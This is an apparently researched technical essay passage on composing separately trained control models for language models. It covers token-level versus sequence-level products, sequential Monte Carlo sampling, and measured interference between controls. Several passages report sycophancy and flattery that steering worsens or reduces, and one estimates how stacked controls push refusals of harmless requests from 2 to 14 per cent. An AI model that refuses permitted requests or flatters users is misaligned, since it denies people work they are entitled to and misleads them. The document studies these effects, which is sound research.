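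Neither of these theorems covers a formal tone, because tone isn't confined to particular positions in the text. For such cases, Kumar and colleagues adapt a third theorem from Bradley and colleagues. It assumes that a whole text can be reversibly represented as a list of features, and that each specialist changes only its own features in that list. Under these assumptions, the combined model gives each specialist's features the same distribution they have under that specialist alone. The theorem applies even if nobody knows what the features are.

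The reasoning is sound for distributions over whole texts. Redescribing the outcomes multiplies every probability density by the same factor. The formula has one more density in the numerator than in the denominator, so one copy of the factor remains, as it should for a density. The result is therefore the same whether we combine the distributions before or after redescribing the outcomes. A plain product of two densities would carry the factor twice, so the order would matter.

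The trouble is that the program rescales at every token instead of once for the whole text. If Z is the factor it divides by at each step, which depends on the text so far, the distribution it draws from is

token-by-token P(y) = b(y) × [p₁(y) / b(y)] × [p₂(y) / b(y)] × … / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)

where y is the complete text and T its length. The proof says that the chain rule of probability turns the token-level rule into the same expression without the Zs. That step is valid in the first two theorems, where every Z equals one, but in general it isn't. Hamidieh and colleagues, who use the same rule, state plainly that the two distributions generally differ.

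Bradley and colleagues note that the image version of the theorem guarantees that the combined distribution is correct but does not provide a way to sample from it. In their tests, a model of yellow objects combined well with models of blue, cyan and magenta objects, but not with models of brown, grey, green or red ones, although the theorem covers every pair.

### A counterexample with two bits

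The following calculation isn't from any of these papers, but it can be checked by hand. Suppose a text consists of two bits, and the base model gives each of the four possible texts a probability of 0.25. Controls A and B are specialists that both leave bit 1 uniform. Control A makes bit 2 equal to 1 with probability 0.9, and control B makes the two bits differ with probability 0.9.

These controls satisfy the condition for styles. Each text can be described by two features, the value of bit 2 and whether the bits differ. The text can be recovered from these features, the features are independent under the base model, and each control changes only one of them.

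| Text | Base model | A alone | B alone | Sequence-level product | Token by token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 00 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.006 |
| 01 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.81 | 0.494 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.250 |
| 11 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.250 |
| Bit 2 is 1 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.744 |
| Bits differ | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.744 |

The sequence-level product keeps both controls at 0.9, as the theorem promises. Sampling token by token gives each of them only 0.744.

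The loss comes from bit 1. Neither specialist alone makes 0 or 1 more probable there, so both ratios are 1 and the program picks each value half the time. If it picks 0, setting bit 2 to 1 satisfies both controls, and the program does this with probability 81/82, or about 0.988. If it picks 1, the controls oppose each other exactly, and bit 2 is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The average of 0.988 and 0.5 is 0.744. The sequence-level product avoids most of this conflict by choosing 0 for bit 1 with probability 0.82.

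Increasing the strengths can't fix this. Bit 1 stays uniform at any strength, and whenever it equals 1, satisfying one control means failing the other. The two success rates therefore add up to at most 1.5, compared with 1.8 under the sequence-level product.

The theorem formally assumes a smooth redescription, which makes little sense for bits, but continuous numbers behave the same way. Suppose the base model draws two independent standard normal numbers, A reduces the variance of their sum (divided by √2) from 1 to 0.1, and B does the same for their difference. The sequence-level product keeps the variances of both the sum and the difference at 0.1, but drawing one number at a time leaves both at about 0.24.

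Something similar could easily happen in a conversation. A user might ask about a weak poem while two controls are on, one against harshness and one against false praise. A reply that opens with "The second stanza" can be both kind and truthful, but one that opens with "Overall, this poem is" has to give a verdict, and the first control discourages a negative verdict while the second discourages a positive one. Either control alone could produce an acceptable reply from either opening, so neither makes the better opening more likely. MOD's greedy rule has the same weakness because it also compares only the next tokens.

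The gap can also occur with a single control. One specialist at a strength of one is exact, because the formula returns that specialist. At a strength of two, the rescaling factors generally vary with the text, so the token-level and sequence-level distributions differ.

### How far apart the two products are in real text

Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) give the clearest demonstration in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*. They gave GPT-2 the prompts "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", and multiplied the two sets of probabilities to find people who are both physicists and authors. They collected 200 completions and scored each with both the token-level and sequence-level products.

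The token-level product gave too much probability to endings such as "a great guy." and too little to "Carl Sagan." The word "a" is a likely next word after both prompts, so it scores well at the first step, even though few completions that start with it fit either prompt especially well. As a check, the same completions were also scored under the prompt "My favorite physicist and author is". The sequence-level scores correlated with these at 0.958, and the token-level scores at only 0.090. This is one pair of prompts on an old model, chosen to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how large the gap usually is.

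The gap can also be small. The same string can be split into tokens in several ways, and language models give a little probability to splits that their tokenizers never produce. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) compares removing those splits token by token with removing them over whole strings, which gives a different distribution. Whole-string correction predicted one collection of text better with every model, but token-by-token correction predicted another better with all models but one. Neither correction changed much, because the models gave the unwanted splits very little probability. Controls that rarely intervene should likewise lose little from token-level sampling. The largest losses are likely where controls intervene strongly and their joint effect depends on earlier choices.

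In a more practical test, Hamidieh and colleagues combined specialists token by token for a weighted sum of their rewards, and compared the result with a model retrained on that sum. When the specialists had been trained on learned reward models, the combination gained between 78 and 108 per cent as much reward as retraining did. For all 11 reward sums tested, its token probabilities were also closer to the retrained model's than the original model's were. On mathematics problems, a combination of one specialist for correctness and one for length stayed within 1.3 percentage points of the retrained model's accuracy and within 15 tokens of its average length.

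Those results suggest that the shortcut often does little harm, at least with very small models. But they don't isolate its effect, because a retrained model also falls short of the mathematical ideal, and the two errors may partly cancel. One group of specialists, trained with DPO on fixed replies, came close to the retrained models' rewards but was no closer to the retrained models' token probabilities than the original model was. Matching a model retrained as a compromise is also a different goal from keeping each control's separate effect.

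### Sampling from the sequence-level product

Sequential Monte Carlo is a statistical method for sampling from a distribution that a program can score but can't draw from directly. *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (Lew, Tan and colleagues, 2023) applies it to steering language models, including the task of satisfying two prompts at once. *Product of Experts for Visual Generation* (Zhang, Murtuza-Lanier and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of resampling to combine image models with physics simulators and other sources.

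*Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Loula, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) sets out the procedure for text. The program writes several partial texts, called particles, in parallel. It extends each one by a token, using the ordinary token-level product, and multiplies the particle's weight by the rescaling factor Z, which it has already computed for that step. It then draws a new set of particles from the old ones in proportion to their weights, which tends to copy high-weight texts and drop low-weight ones. It sets all the weights equal before moving on to the next token.

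The weights restore the factors that token-level sampling divides out. In the two-bit example, Z at the second bit is 1.64 if bit 1 is 0, and 0.36 if it is 1. Out of 100 particles, about 50 start with each value. The total weights of these two groups are about 82 and 18, so after resampling about 82 particles start with 0, and both controls are back at 0.9. With enough particles, the result gets arbitrarily close to the sequence-level product.

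Resampling along the way saves a lot of computation. A program could instead finish all the texts and weight them at the end, but Loula and colleagues note that the number of samples needed then grows exponentially with the KL divergence between the two distributions. For the two bits, the divergence of the sequence-level product from the token-level one is 0.22. For a text of 50 such pairs, it would be about 11, which calls for roughly 65,000 finished texts. Resampling after each pair corrects the errors as they arise.

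In practice, small numbers of particles have brought some benefit. Loula and colleagues tested ten particles on tasks where the token-level product already ruled out every token that broke a formal grammar. Correcting the weights raised accuracy from 55.9 to 59.7 per cent on turning questions into database queries. It also raised a score for drug-likeness from 0.189 to 0.228 on designing molecules, but made no significant difference on a planning task. Loula and colleagues call these gains modest and suggest that token-level errors may be worse in ordinary prose than in code.

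Chan and colleagues also used ten particles, to multiply the outputs of two language models or of one model under two prompts. On most of their tasks, which included arithmetic and sorting words, the product outperformed both of its parts. Runs that came closer to the sequence-level product mostly had higher accuracy. Their program can work on bytes instead of tokens, so the models needn't share a vocabulary. Their framework would allow ratios to a base model, but they tested only products, averages, minima and maxima. None of these experiments combined controls against undesired behaviours, and nearly all of the tasks had answers a program could check.

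### What the repair costs

With ten particles, the system writes ten texts instead of one. A base model with three specialists would then need 40 model evaluations per token, compared with one for the base model alone, though a graphics processor can run many of them at once and the specialists may be small. A chatbot could also no longer show words as it writes them, because resampling can discard text that the user has already read.

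Using more particles can't correct for overlap between controls, because the sequence-level product includes a shared preference twice. With two copies of control A, bit 2 would equal 1 with probability 0.988 instead of 0.9, even if sampling were exact.

Conflicts are harder to handle when they appear long after the choice that caused them. In the two-bit example, the conflict appears at the next step, but an opening sentence can cause one that appears only a hundred tokens later. By then, resampling may have removed every particle with a better opening.

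Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, deal with this by training a *twist function*, which predicts from a partial text how well its possible continuations will score. The ideal twist averages the final score over everything the base model might write next:

twist(text so far) = Σ b(rest | text so far) × score(complete text)

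where the sum runs over all possible continuations. With the ideal twist, the program could sample the sequence-level product exactly with a single particle. The sum has far too many terms to compute, so they train a neural network to approximate it. They used the method to draw toxic text from a model for safety testing and to write reviews with a chosen sentiment, with one target at a time.

Modular control is meant to let developers add controls without retraining, but using a twist with several controls loses part of that advantage. In the two-bit example, the ideal twist for control A alone is 1 whether bit 1 is 0 or 1, and the same is true of control B. For both controls together, the ideal values are 1.64 and 0.36 respectively. Multiplying the separate twists gives 1 in both cases and misses the conflict between the controls, so a developer has to train the twist on the combination.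 One network might cover a range of control strengths if it took them as inputs, but adding a new control would still require retraining.

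## How far controls disturb one another when measured

Real control models meet the conditions of these theorems only roughly, so experiments are needed to measure how much they disturb one another. Few published experiments show this, because most leave out some of the combinations or some of the scores.

### Four conditions, every behaviour

For an insult control and a flattery control, an adequate test has four conditions: neither control, each one alone, and both together. The tester scores insults and flattery in all four, which gives two different quantities. The *cross-effect* is the change in one behaviour when the other behaviour's control comes on, such as the rate of insults with the flattery control alone minus the rate with neither. Written out for the four conditions, the interaction is

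interaction = both − A alone − B alone + neither

This equals the cross-effect with the insult control on minus the cross-effect with it off. The controls are separable only if both cross-effects are zero at every strength, so the tester must repeat the four conditions at several strengths.

Testing three controls takes five conditions: none, each alone and all together. These show whether the combined effect differs from the sum of the individual effects, but not which pair is responsible. Three more conditions, one for each pair, would identify it. With ten controls, testing none, each alone and every pair takes 56 conditions.

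Interactions are also harder to detect than simple effects, because they combine four noisy estimates. If each rate is near 10 per cent and comes from 1,000 replies, its standard error is about 1 percentage point, and the standard error of the interaction is about 2 points. An interaction smaller than about 4 points could easily be due to chance.

### Percentage points or log-odds

As in the three-token example, the verdict can depend on the scale. These numbers are also invented:

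| Condition | Insulting replies | Flattering replies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither control | 10% | 40% |
| Insult control only | 1% | 45% |
| Flattery control only | 20% | 10% |
| Both controls | 3% | 12% |
| Interaction in percentage points | −8 | −3 |
| Interaction in log-odds | +0.31 | 0.00 |

Whether the insult control appears to limit the flattery control's effect on insults depends on the scale. In percentage points, it seems to, since the flattery control raises the insult rate by 10 points when the insult control is off and by only 2 when it is on. In log-odds, the effect is larger with the insult control on, because the flattery control then multiplies the odds of an insult by 3.06, compared with 2.25 when the insult control is off.

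Both descriptions are correct. A developer counting insulted users would care about the change in percentage points, while one who had promised to keep insults at 1 per cent would care that the rate has tripled. Zero interaction in log-odds doesn't make the controls separable, since the insult control still raises flattery. Publishing the four rates for each behaviour is safest, because anyone can calculate the other measures from them.

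Real figures show the same dependence on scale. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* gives results in all four conditions for two toxicity controls on a model with 1.4 billion parameters. The controls are PPLM and a filter that draws up to four continuations and stops at the first one a classifier rates as safe. The table shows the chance that at least one of 25 continuations is toxic.

| Condition | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
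| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither control | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| PPLM only | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| Filter only | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Both controls | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| Interaction in percentage points | +3 | +17 |
| Interaction in log-odds | +0.34 | +0.33 |

The last two rows are calculated from the published figures, and rounding in those figures alone could shift the final value by about 0.3. In log-odds, the shortfall from combining the controls is about the same for toxic and non-toxic prompts. In points, it seems to occur mainly on non-toxic prompts, but the filter leaves only 5 points of toxicity there, so PPLM can't remove its usual 19. Since both controls target toxicity, the table can't show whether either would disturb a second behaviour.

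### Interaction terms for reasoning and tool use

Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning and Tool-use Compete in Agentic RL*, applied the log-odds version to agents, which are language models that alternate between reasoning and calling tools such as a search engine. They trained three variants of one base model. One learned only from the reasoning tokens, one only from the tool-call tokens, and one from both. Each variant answered every question 50 times to give a success rate per question.

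The full method uses six variants and solves six equations for six coefficients. Solving them for the reasoning–tool coefficient gives the formula above, with log-odds of success as the score:

interaction = z(both) − z(reasoning only) − z(tools only) + z(base)

The other two variants pass tokens back and forth between separately trained models, and they affect only the remaining coefficients.

The reasoning–tool term was negative on most questions, so training both skills together gave less than the sum of their separate gains. The negative terms were concentrated on questions that either skill alone answered well. Some of this may be a ceiling effect. If the base model succeeds 20 per cent of the time and each single-skill model 90 per cent, adding the gains in log-odds predicts 99.7 per cent for a model trained on both. Fifty answers are too few to measure a rate that high. A perfect score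 has infinite log-odds, so it needs a cap, and a cap at 99 per cent would produce a negative term even if the skills did not interfere.

Li and colleagues also found, however, that the parameter updates for the two kinds of token pointed in nearly perpendicular directions. Giving each skill its own small set of trainable parameters raised a 3-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on seven question-answering benchmarks from 0.336 to 0.399.

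The study is a good example of the method, but it concerns trained skills that share parameters, not behaviour controls. It also defines the interaction as zero for any variant that combines separately trained models during generation, although anyone adding control models together needs to measure that interaction.

### GeDi with one control and with three

Most direct measurements of separately trained controls date from 2022 and use small models. Gu, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *A Distributional Lens for Multi-Aspect Controllable Text Generation*, ran GeDi with a sentiment control, a topic control and a toxicity control at once. They tried all eight combinations of two sentiments and four news topics, always with the toxicity control on, and generated 175 texts for each. Classifiers scored the results, in per cent:

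| Attribute | Control alone | Three controls, average | Three controls, lowest to highest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Negative | 93.9 | 91.1 | 84.2 to 94.9 |
| Positive | 70.7 | 61.0 | 53.7 to 72.3 |
| World news | 73.4 | 70.7 | 61.4 to 80.0 |
| Sports | 85.7 | 74.6 | 74.3 to 74.8 |
| Business | 75.7 | 65.0 | 54.3 to 75.7 |
| Science and technology | 98.0 | 85.2 | 80.1 to 90.2 |
| Non-toxic | 94.9 | 94.2 | 90.6 to 96.6 |

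Non-toxicity hardly changed and negative sentiment lost about 3 points, but four of the other attributes lost between 10 and 13.

Some of the loss may be dilution, because Gu and colleagues describe the usual way of combining such controls as interpolation. But the loss also depended on which controls were combined, whereas dilution would weaken a control by about the same amount in any combination. The business control kept its full score of 75.7 alongside negative sentiment but fell to 54.3 alongside positive sentiment. The world news control scored 80.0 with negative sentiment and 61.4 with positive. These gaps are too large to be sampling noise, and they fit the negative slant of world and business news described earlier.

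Gu and colleagues suggest that controls interfere because each one pulls the text towards the centre of its own training examples, and a point midway between two centres may lie where few texts have both attributes. Their method instead learns one shared representation from all the data, then searches it for places where examples of every wanted attribute lie close together. It scored 91.7 for business with positive sentiment.

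The steady toxicity score offers limited reassurance because Gu and colleagues didn't choose prompts that provoke toxic text, which made toxicity easier to control. With their own method, requesting negative instead of positive text, which seems harmless, lowered average non-toxicity from 95.8 to 85.7 per cent.

The experiment also falls short of the four-condition test. For single controls, it reports only the score for the attribute being controlled, so it doesn't give, for example, the toxicity of text under the sentiment control alone. It includes no runs with pairs of controls. Readers can tell that the controls weakened and that the partner mattered, but they can't calculate a cross-effect or an interaction.

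### Two, three and four controls

GeDi did much worse on restaurant reviews. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *An Extensible Plug-and-Play Method for Multi-Aspect Controllable Text Generation*, used it to control both the sentiment of a review and which of three cuisines it was about. Sentiment accuracy stayed above 99 per cent, but cuisine accuracy fell from 97.3 per cent with one control to 51.4 per cent with two, where guessing would give 33 per cent. Perplexity rose from 364 to 617.

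The two accuracies average 75.4, the second-best result of the six systems compared, even though one control had lost most of its effect. The imbalance suggests that the sentiment control was too strong relative to the other control, and different strengths might have spread the loss more evenly.

Even GeDi's sentiment score is doubtful, because human raters gave its text only 1.67 out of 5 for showing the requested sentiment, compared with 3.71 and 4.44 for the other two systems they rated. Huang and colleagues think the raters marked the text down because it was often ambivalent and disfluent. A control can evidently get an almost perfect score from a classifier without producing text that people recognise as positive or negative.

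The same study measures the effect of adding more controls, but only for plug-ins that act inside the model. Prefix-tuning inserts trained vectors into every attention layer. Prompt Gating, which Huang and colleagues designed, adds its vectors outside those layers and limits their size. They trained each plug-in separately. The third control was for tense and the fourth for required keywords.

| Controls | Prefix-tuning: sentiment | Prefix-tuning: topic | Prompt Gating: sentiment | Prompt Gating: topic |
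| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 84.8 | 78.5 | 95.7 | 83.0 |
| 2 | 47.5 | 69.1 | 84.8 | 75.0 |
| 3 | 44.9 | 54.4 | 76.9 | 62.7 |
| 4 | 37.3 | 32.5 | 75.3 | 62.5 |

Prefix-tuning controls sentiment no better than chance when two controls are combined, and with four it no longer controls topic either. Prompt Gating does far better, but its sentiment accuracy still drops by 20 points between one control and four. Adding the fourth control, a keyword, does very little harm, perhaps because it constrains only a few words of a review. The harm from a new control may depend more on what it does than on how many are already in use.

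Huang and colleagues trace the damage to the attention layers, where the inserted vectors interact and the disturbance builds up from layer to layer. Controls that add logits can't interfere in this way, though they can in others, so the GeDi figures are more relevant here.

### Combinations missing from the training data

Developers can rarely collect examples of every combination of attributes they might want. In *Benchmarking and Improving Compositional Generalization of Multi-aspect Controllable Text Generation*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of missing combinations by removing one from the training data and then requesting text with it. They repeated this for every combination in four collections of reviews.

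FUDGE, which reweights the next token with a trained classifier, scored 59.4 per cent on combinations in its training data and 42.1 on the missing ones. The method of Gu and colleagues dropped from 84.8 to 55.6. CTRL, a model trained on texts labelled for all their attributes together, only went from 78.9 to 75.1. (PPLM also lost very little, but it scored about 41 per cent on both.)

The large drops are surprising, since a control for one attribute never uses labels for combinations. Correlated training data probably explains part of them. If the training data has no negative reviews of one product, a control for that product learns only from positive reviews, so it also learns to make text positive. A model trained with both labels on every text can separate the two attributes. This is the problem of matched data again, and it suggests that separately trained controls work worst on combinations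 missing from the training data. The figures are averages over all the attributes, so they don't show which control became less effective.

### Dialect and coverage

A single control can also change things that no other control targets. Xu and colleagues measured this on GPT-2 Medium using pairs of non-toxic tweets with the same meaning, one in African-American English and the other in what they call White-Aligned English. The unsteered model's perplexity was about three times as high on the African-American English tweets as on the White-Aligned English ones, and this ratio rose to almost 400 as they increased GeDi's strength. The strongest setting therefore multiplied perplexity on African-American English by a factor more than a hundred times as large as the one for White-Aligned English, which is an interaction between control and dialect on a log scale.

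PPLM had a milder effect, multiplying perplexity by 2.1 on the non-toxic White-Aligned tweets and by 4.3 on non-toxic tweets that mention minority identities. Part of the increase on all these tweets is probably unrelated to dialect or identity, because the controls were trained on online comments instead of tweets.

Perplexity on existing tweets doesn't measure what a model would write, so Xu and colleagues also asked crowdworkers to compare continuations. More than 80 per cent of them found GeDi's continuations less on-topic than the unsteered model's. They judged GeDi's more on-topic half as often after prompts in African-American English as after White-Aligned prompts.

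*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* found similar damage in models trained from scratch on data without the more toxic documents, which is a change to the training data rather than an output control. It measured the damage as an increase in loss, the logarithm of perplexity. Filtering raised the loss on text about every group. The increase was largest for text about Hispanic Americans, even though the unfiltered model had its lowest loss on that text, 3.46 against 3.68 for text about European Americans.

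The same paper proves that loss can miss serious side effects. If an output filter accepts at least a fraction ε of the model's texts, it can't raise the loss per token by more than

ln(1/ε) / n

where n is the length of the text in tokens. With ε at one quarter and a text of 100 tokens, the limit is 0.014, which is negligible. A filter could reject every text about female actors and stay within that limit. A large increase in loss is evidence of bias, but a small one doesn't rule it out.

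### Newer models

No study seems to have trained separate output-level controls for three or more undesired behaviours and reported every cross-effect, although the search was limited and may have missed one. Recent work on DExperts is much narrower. Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, repeated the toxicity experiment, again on GPT-2, in its smallest version. They lowered the control strength from 2.0 to 1.5 because the text was repetitive, and scored toxicity and speed. *UniDetox* (2025) applied DExperts to three models with about 7 billion parameters each and found that its success at reducing toxicity varied among them. Side effects may well vary too. If so, a table of cross-effects for one base model wouldn't apply to another.

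The closest match to such a table comes from activation steering, which adds a vector to a model's internal activations while it runs. *SteeringSafety* (2025) steered one behaviour at a time and scored many others. Whatever the target, the largest side effects were on social behaviours, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and on moral judgement. These effects exceeded 10 per cent on Llama-3.1-8B and reached about 5 per cent on the other models. Reasoning was largely unaffected. Suppressing refusals made sycophancy worse, and reducing one kind of bias could increase another. The side effects depended on the combination of steering method, model and target behaviour, so no single ranking of safe and risky controls held in every case.

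*From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) tested two interventions against sycophancy, separately and together, on 300 questions and measured how much of the gap between sycophantic and non-sycophantic behaviour they closed. The intervention applied while the model processes the prompt closed 54.5 per cent of the gap, and the one applied while it writes the reply closed 21.0 per cent. Together they closed 74.9 per cent, against a sum of 75.5, so the interaction was only −0.6 points. However, both interventions target sycophancy, so their near-perfect addition doesn't imply that either leaves other behaviours unchanged.

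Evidence on whether controls with separate targets disturb one another is mixed, even for sycophancy alone. *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering* (2026) built one control against sycophancy and another against hallucination (inventing facts). The paper tested each control alone, using separate judges to check whether it disturbed the other behaviour, and concludes that the two work through largely separate mechanisms. The score for how little their attention heads overlap was 97.6 per cent in a medical model and 85.7 per cent in a general one.

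*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) tested how reducing sycophancy affects a different behaviour, updating on evidence. A model should resist a user who only insists, but change its answer when the user supplies real evidence. Making models yield less to insistence often made them update less on evidence too, even when training targeted both goals together. The two behaviours relied on overlapping neurons and attention heads, and removing the shared part of their steering directions helped modestly on some models. A sycophancy control can therefore look separable from hallucination but still interfere with updating, and a developer who doesn't measure updating would miss this side effect.

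## Whether the method holds up in general-purpose assistants

An assistant must still update on evidence and reason well while controls run, as well as write working code, follow instructions, answer harmless questions and stop when the reply is complete. Several experiments with logit ensembling have tested some of these abilities, but they mostly add one control at a time or combine skills instead of controls against undesired behaviours.

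### Proxy-tuning

Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, used the DExperts formula to turn a raw language model into an assistant. (The two papers share a lead author.) A raw model has only learned to continue text, and developers normally make it an assistant by fine-tuning it on instructions and human judgements. Llama 2 has a raw and a chat version at each size. Proxy-tuning takes the smallest pair, with 7 billion parameters each, and adds the difference between them to a larger raw model:

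steered z(v) = z_large(v) + [z_small chat(v) − z_small raw(v)]

The chat version is the expert, the raw version is the anti-expert, and the control strength is one. Regrouping the terms gives z_small chat + [z_large − z_small raw], which is a small assistant plus what a larger model has learned from more extensive training.

The table shows results in per cent for the 70-billion-parameter model. For AlpacaFarm, GPT-4 compared replies to open-ended instructions with those of an older OpenAI model. GSM contains arithmetic word problems, ToxiGen contains lists of hateful statements for the model to continue, and TruthfulQA contains misleading questions.

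| Test | Small chat model | Large raw model | Large model, proxy-tuned | Large chat model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlpacaFarm, replies preferred | 82.5 | 3.7 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| GSM, correct | 23.0 | 9.6 | 32.0 | 51.8 |
| ToxiGen, toxic | 0.0 | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 55.9 | 42.3 | 59.2 | 68.3 |
| TruthfulQA, true and informative | 81.3 | 53.9 | 85.1 | 79.6 |

On average, proxy-tuning closed about 88 per cent of the gap between the raw model and the chat model, with large differences between tests. The proxy-tuned model beat the chat model on open-ended TruthfulQA questions, closing more than the whole gap, but it closed only about half of the gap in arithmetic. Manner and caution seem to transfer from a small model more fully than mathematical skill does.

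These figures are dated, since Llama 2 is far weaker than current assistants, but they show that adding logits at every token doesn't necessarily ruin an assistant. They don't show that several controls can work together, because Liu and colleagues used only one pair of models, which combined everything Llama 2's developers had taught the chat model. On TruthfulQA, the expert also received a system prompt requesting safe and honest answers, which the two raw models did not, so part of the control came from the prompt.

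A large base model doesn't always help, either. With a small code specialist as the expert, the steered 70-billion-parameter model solved 70.7 per cent of one set of programming problems within ten attempts, while the specialist alone solved 68.9 per cent. On a second set, the steered model solved 50.6 per cent and the specialist 53.6 per cent. A developer who wanted only code could have run the specialist by itself with similar results.

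### Control strength and declined answers

Liu and colleagues also varied the control strength from 0.2 to 2.0 on TruthfulQA. The share of truthful answers rose throughout, but the share of informative answers peaked at 0.4. They suggest that too much tuning makes the model more likely to decline to answer. A refusal can count as truthful because it contains no false claim, so a developer who measured only truthfulness would keep increasing the strength.

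At a strength of one, the large proxy-tuned model gave informative answers 92.8 per cent of the time, slightly less often than the raw model's 93.6 per cent. With several controls, small side effects could multiply. Suppose an assistant refuses 2 per cent of harmless requests, and each of three controls doubles the odds of a refusal. At full strength, the three together would multiply the odds by eight and raise the refusal rate to 14 per cent. A test such as ToxiGen wouldn't reveal this, because refusing to continue a list of hateful statements is the right response, so the tester would need to include harmless requests as well.

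### Long reasoning

The original DExperts experiments generated at most 20 tokens at a time. A reasoning model may write thousands before it answers, and small disturbances could build up over that length. *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025) applied a control to replies of up to 8,192 tokens. The expert was a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, the anti-expert was the same model before it was trained on long reasoning, and the base model was Qwen2.5-32B, which doesn't reason at length by itself.

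The base model averaged 35.0 per cent on six tests of mathematics, science and coding, and the control raised this to 42.5. A fully fine-tuned model of the same size averaged 60.2. The steered model also used words associated with checking and correcting earlier steps far more often, so the control remained effective over long texts. The steered model's faults included inventing contradictions and failing to recover from wrong assumptions.

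Zhang and colleagues then trained the expert further on mathematics problems that either it or the base model had got wrong. Most of the mathematics scores improved, but the coding score fell from 54.1 to 52.4. The coding test had 200 problems, so that drop could easily be chance, but the extra training clearly didn't improve coding as well.

This control was meant to change the reasoning, but a control against insults or flattery would ideally leave the reasoning alone and might not need to run during it. *Think in Parallel, Answer as One* (2025) has a single model write several chains of reasoning and, only after they end, averages the logits from all of them to write one shared answer. A developer could switch on tone controls at the same point, though someone would have to test whether steering only the answer is enough.

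These experiments also score only single replies to single prompts, so they would miss any effect that builds up over a conversation. A control's influence might grow from turn to turn, because each steered reply becomes part of the input for the next.

### Code, safety and general quality

Shi and colleagues came closer to a full assistant by using MOD to combine three Tulu 2 models, specialised in code, safety and general reply quality. The next table gives the weights in that order. BBH is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The Toxigen score is the percentage of toxic outputs, and the other scores are percentages of correct answers.

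| Model or weights | Coding | Toxigen | BBH | GSM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code specialist | 41.68 | 5.0 | 49.1 | 33.0 |
| Safety specialist | 26.2 | 0.0 | 48.3 | 45.5 |
| Quality specialist | 27.4 | 1.1 | 49.4 | 49.5 |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.34 | 21.95 | 0.01 | 55.74 | 48.5 |
| 0.57, 0.10, 0.33 | 35.37 | 0.63 | 55.0 | 49.0 |
| 0.75, 0.10, 0.15 | 45.12 | 0.58 | 52.96 | 44.0 |

With equal weights, the mixture almost never produced toxic text and beat every specialist at reasoning, but it was worse at coding than all three. Dilution explains most of the coding loss, because the code specialist had only a third of the weight and the other two were general models that coded much less well. Dilution alone, however, would leave the mixture's score somewhere between those of the specialists. The scores fit the standard set of 164 programming problems, on which the equal mixture would have solved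 36, the safety specialist 43 and the quality specialist 45. Those differences of seven and nine problems could be chance, but the drop from the code specialist's 41.68% to the mixture's 22% is much too large to be.

Giving the code specialist three quarters of the weight raised the coding score to 45.12 and kept toxicity at 0.58 per cent. The improvements of 7.9 to 33.3 per cent reported in the abstract for this mixture are relative to the code specialist alone. The mixture did worse at arithmetic than either of the other two specialists, and it solved only about six more coding problems than the code specialist.

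The weights strongly affect the results, and equal weights aren't a safe default. Because the weights must sum to one, raising one means lowering another. Almost all the change from the first mixture to the second was weight moved from safety to code, and coding improved by 13 points while toxicity rose by 0.6. The third mixture moved weight from quality to code, which improved coding by another 10 points but lowered arithmetic by 5.

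Testing three mixtures isn't enough to find the best setting or to show how sharply scores drop around it. Shi and colleagues say they set the weights "without careful picking", but they identified the best mixture from the same scores they report, which tends to overstate how well it performs. In steps of 0.05, there are 231 ways to divide the weight among three models and about 10 million ways to divide it among ten. Searching that many settings would require a good automatic score for everything the assistant has to do. The experiment also fits MOD's theory only loosely, because the code specialist has 7 billion parameters and the others have 13 billion, so the three can't share the reference model that the derivation assumes.

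### Mathematics and coding

Kumar and colleagues combined a mathematics specialist and a coding specialist, both fine-tuned from Gemma 2 2B. Their rule applies every specialist at full strength, so there is no dilution. They tested the base model, each specialist alone, and both together, which are the four conditions needed to measure an interaction. However, they tested skills, not undesired behaviours. The last column is calculated from the published scores.

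| Test | Base model | Coding only | Mathematics only | Both | Interaction in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K, word problems | 3.2 | 3.2 | 50.2 | 41.2 | −9.0 |
| MATH, competition problems | 16.3 | 16.7 | 25.5 | 24.2 | −1.7 |
| HumanEval+, coding | 3.7 | 24.4 | 13.4 | 30.5 | −3.6 |
| MBPP+, coding | 33.9 | 38.1 | 32.8 | 39.4 | +2.4 |

The combination kept most of both skills, but it scored 9 points lower on word problems than the mathematics specialist. The test has 1,319 problems, so chance is very unlikely to explain the gap. The coding specialist did this harm when the model had gained some skill at word problems. When added to the base model by itself, it left the score at exactly 3.2, so a developer who tested it only there would have concluded that it didn't affect arithmetic.

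On HumanEval+, the combination scored 30.5 per cent, 6.1 points more than the coding specialist. The mathematics specialist alone raised the base model's score by 9.7 points, perhaps because its training also taught it to answer a question instead of continuing the text. Adding the two specialists' separate gains to the base model's score predicts 34.1 per cent. The combination fell short of this by only six problems out of 164, so the result is consistent with simple addition and gives no sign that the two skills reinforced each other.

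### Replies that don't stop

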